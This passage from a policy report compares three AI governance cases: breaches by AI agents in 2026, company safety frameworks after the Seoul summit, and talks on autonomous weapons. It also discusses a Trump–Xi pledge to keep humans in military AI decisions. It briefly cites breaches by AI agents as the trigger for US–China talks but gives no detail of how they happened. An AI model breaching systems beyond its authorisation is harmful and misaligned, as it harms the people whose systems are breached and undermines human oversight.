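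Two days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi had discussed military AI themselves. Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their governments had made a similar pledge about nuclear weapons in 2024. The new pledge is broader but still falls well short of what campaigners want, because a general could approve an operation and let machines choose every target. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

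### Comparing the three cases

| | Breaches by AI agents | Company safety frameworks | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breaches in June and July 2026 | The Seoul summit's programme | Academics' warnings and a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch |
| Forum | Security Council, US–China summit, White House | AI Seoul Summit | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons |
| Who put it there | France; American and Chinese leaders; the Trump administration | The British and South Korean governments | Campaigners, then France as chair |
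| Result | A briefing, a promised channel, a company accord | Ten of 16 companies published on time | A decision to draft rules |
| Time to result | Two to three months | Nearly nine months | 13 years |
| Binding? | No | No, though some later laws are | Undecided |

The times in the table measure different things. After the breaches, the United States and China agreed to talk and to build a channel. About a year after the Human Rights Watch report, governments agreed to talk about autonomous weapons, but they took another 13 years to decide to draft rules. The United States and China may now be about where the weapons talks were in 2013, with a subject and a schedule but no shared definitions. On loss and damage, 31 years passed between Vanuatu's proposal and the decision to create a fund.

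The weapons talks show that a secure place on an agenda does not guarantee a result, and the White House accord shows that governments and companies can act without an international agenda. The Libyan report shows that a shocking event is not always enough to bring about action.

The three cases cannot show why some subjects move faster. They differ in forum, subject, decision rule and the interests of the strongest states, and any of these could explain the differences in speed. So could who had to act, since a company can publish a document on its own. Two of the three cases were also included because they produced results. A fair test would list every serious AI incident and every summit promise since 2023, including the forgotten ones, and trace what governments did about each.

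Until someone does that, the idea that named parties and fixed dates help turn agenda items into action is only a reasonable guess from the Seoul record. It will soon face a small test, because six companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, while Washington and Beijing have set no public date for defining an incident. If the guess is right, the companies should hire their auditors before the two governments define an incident.
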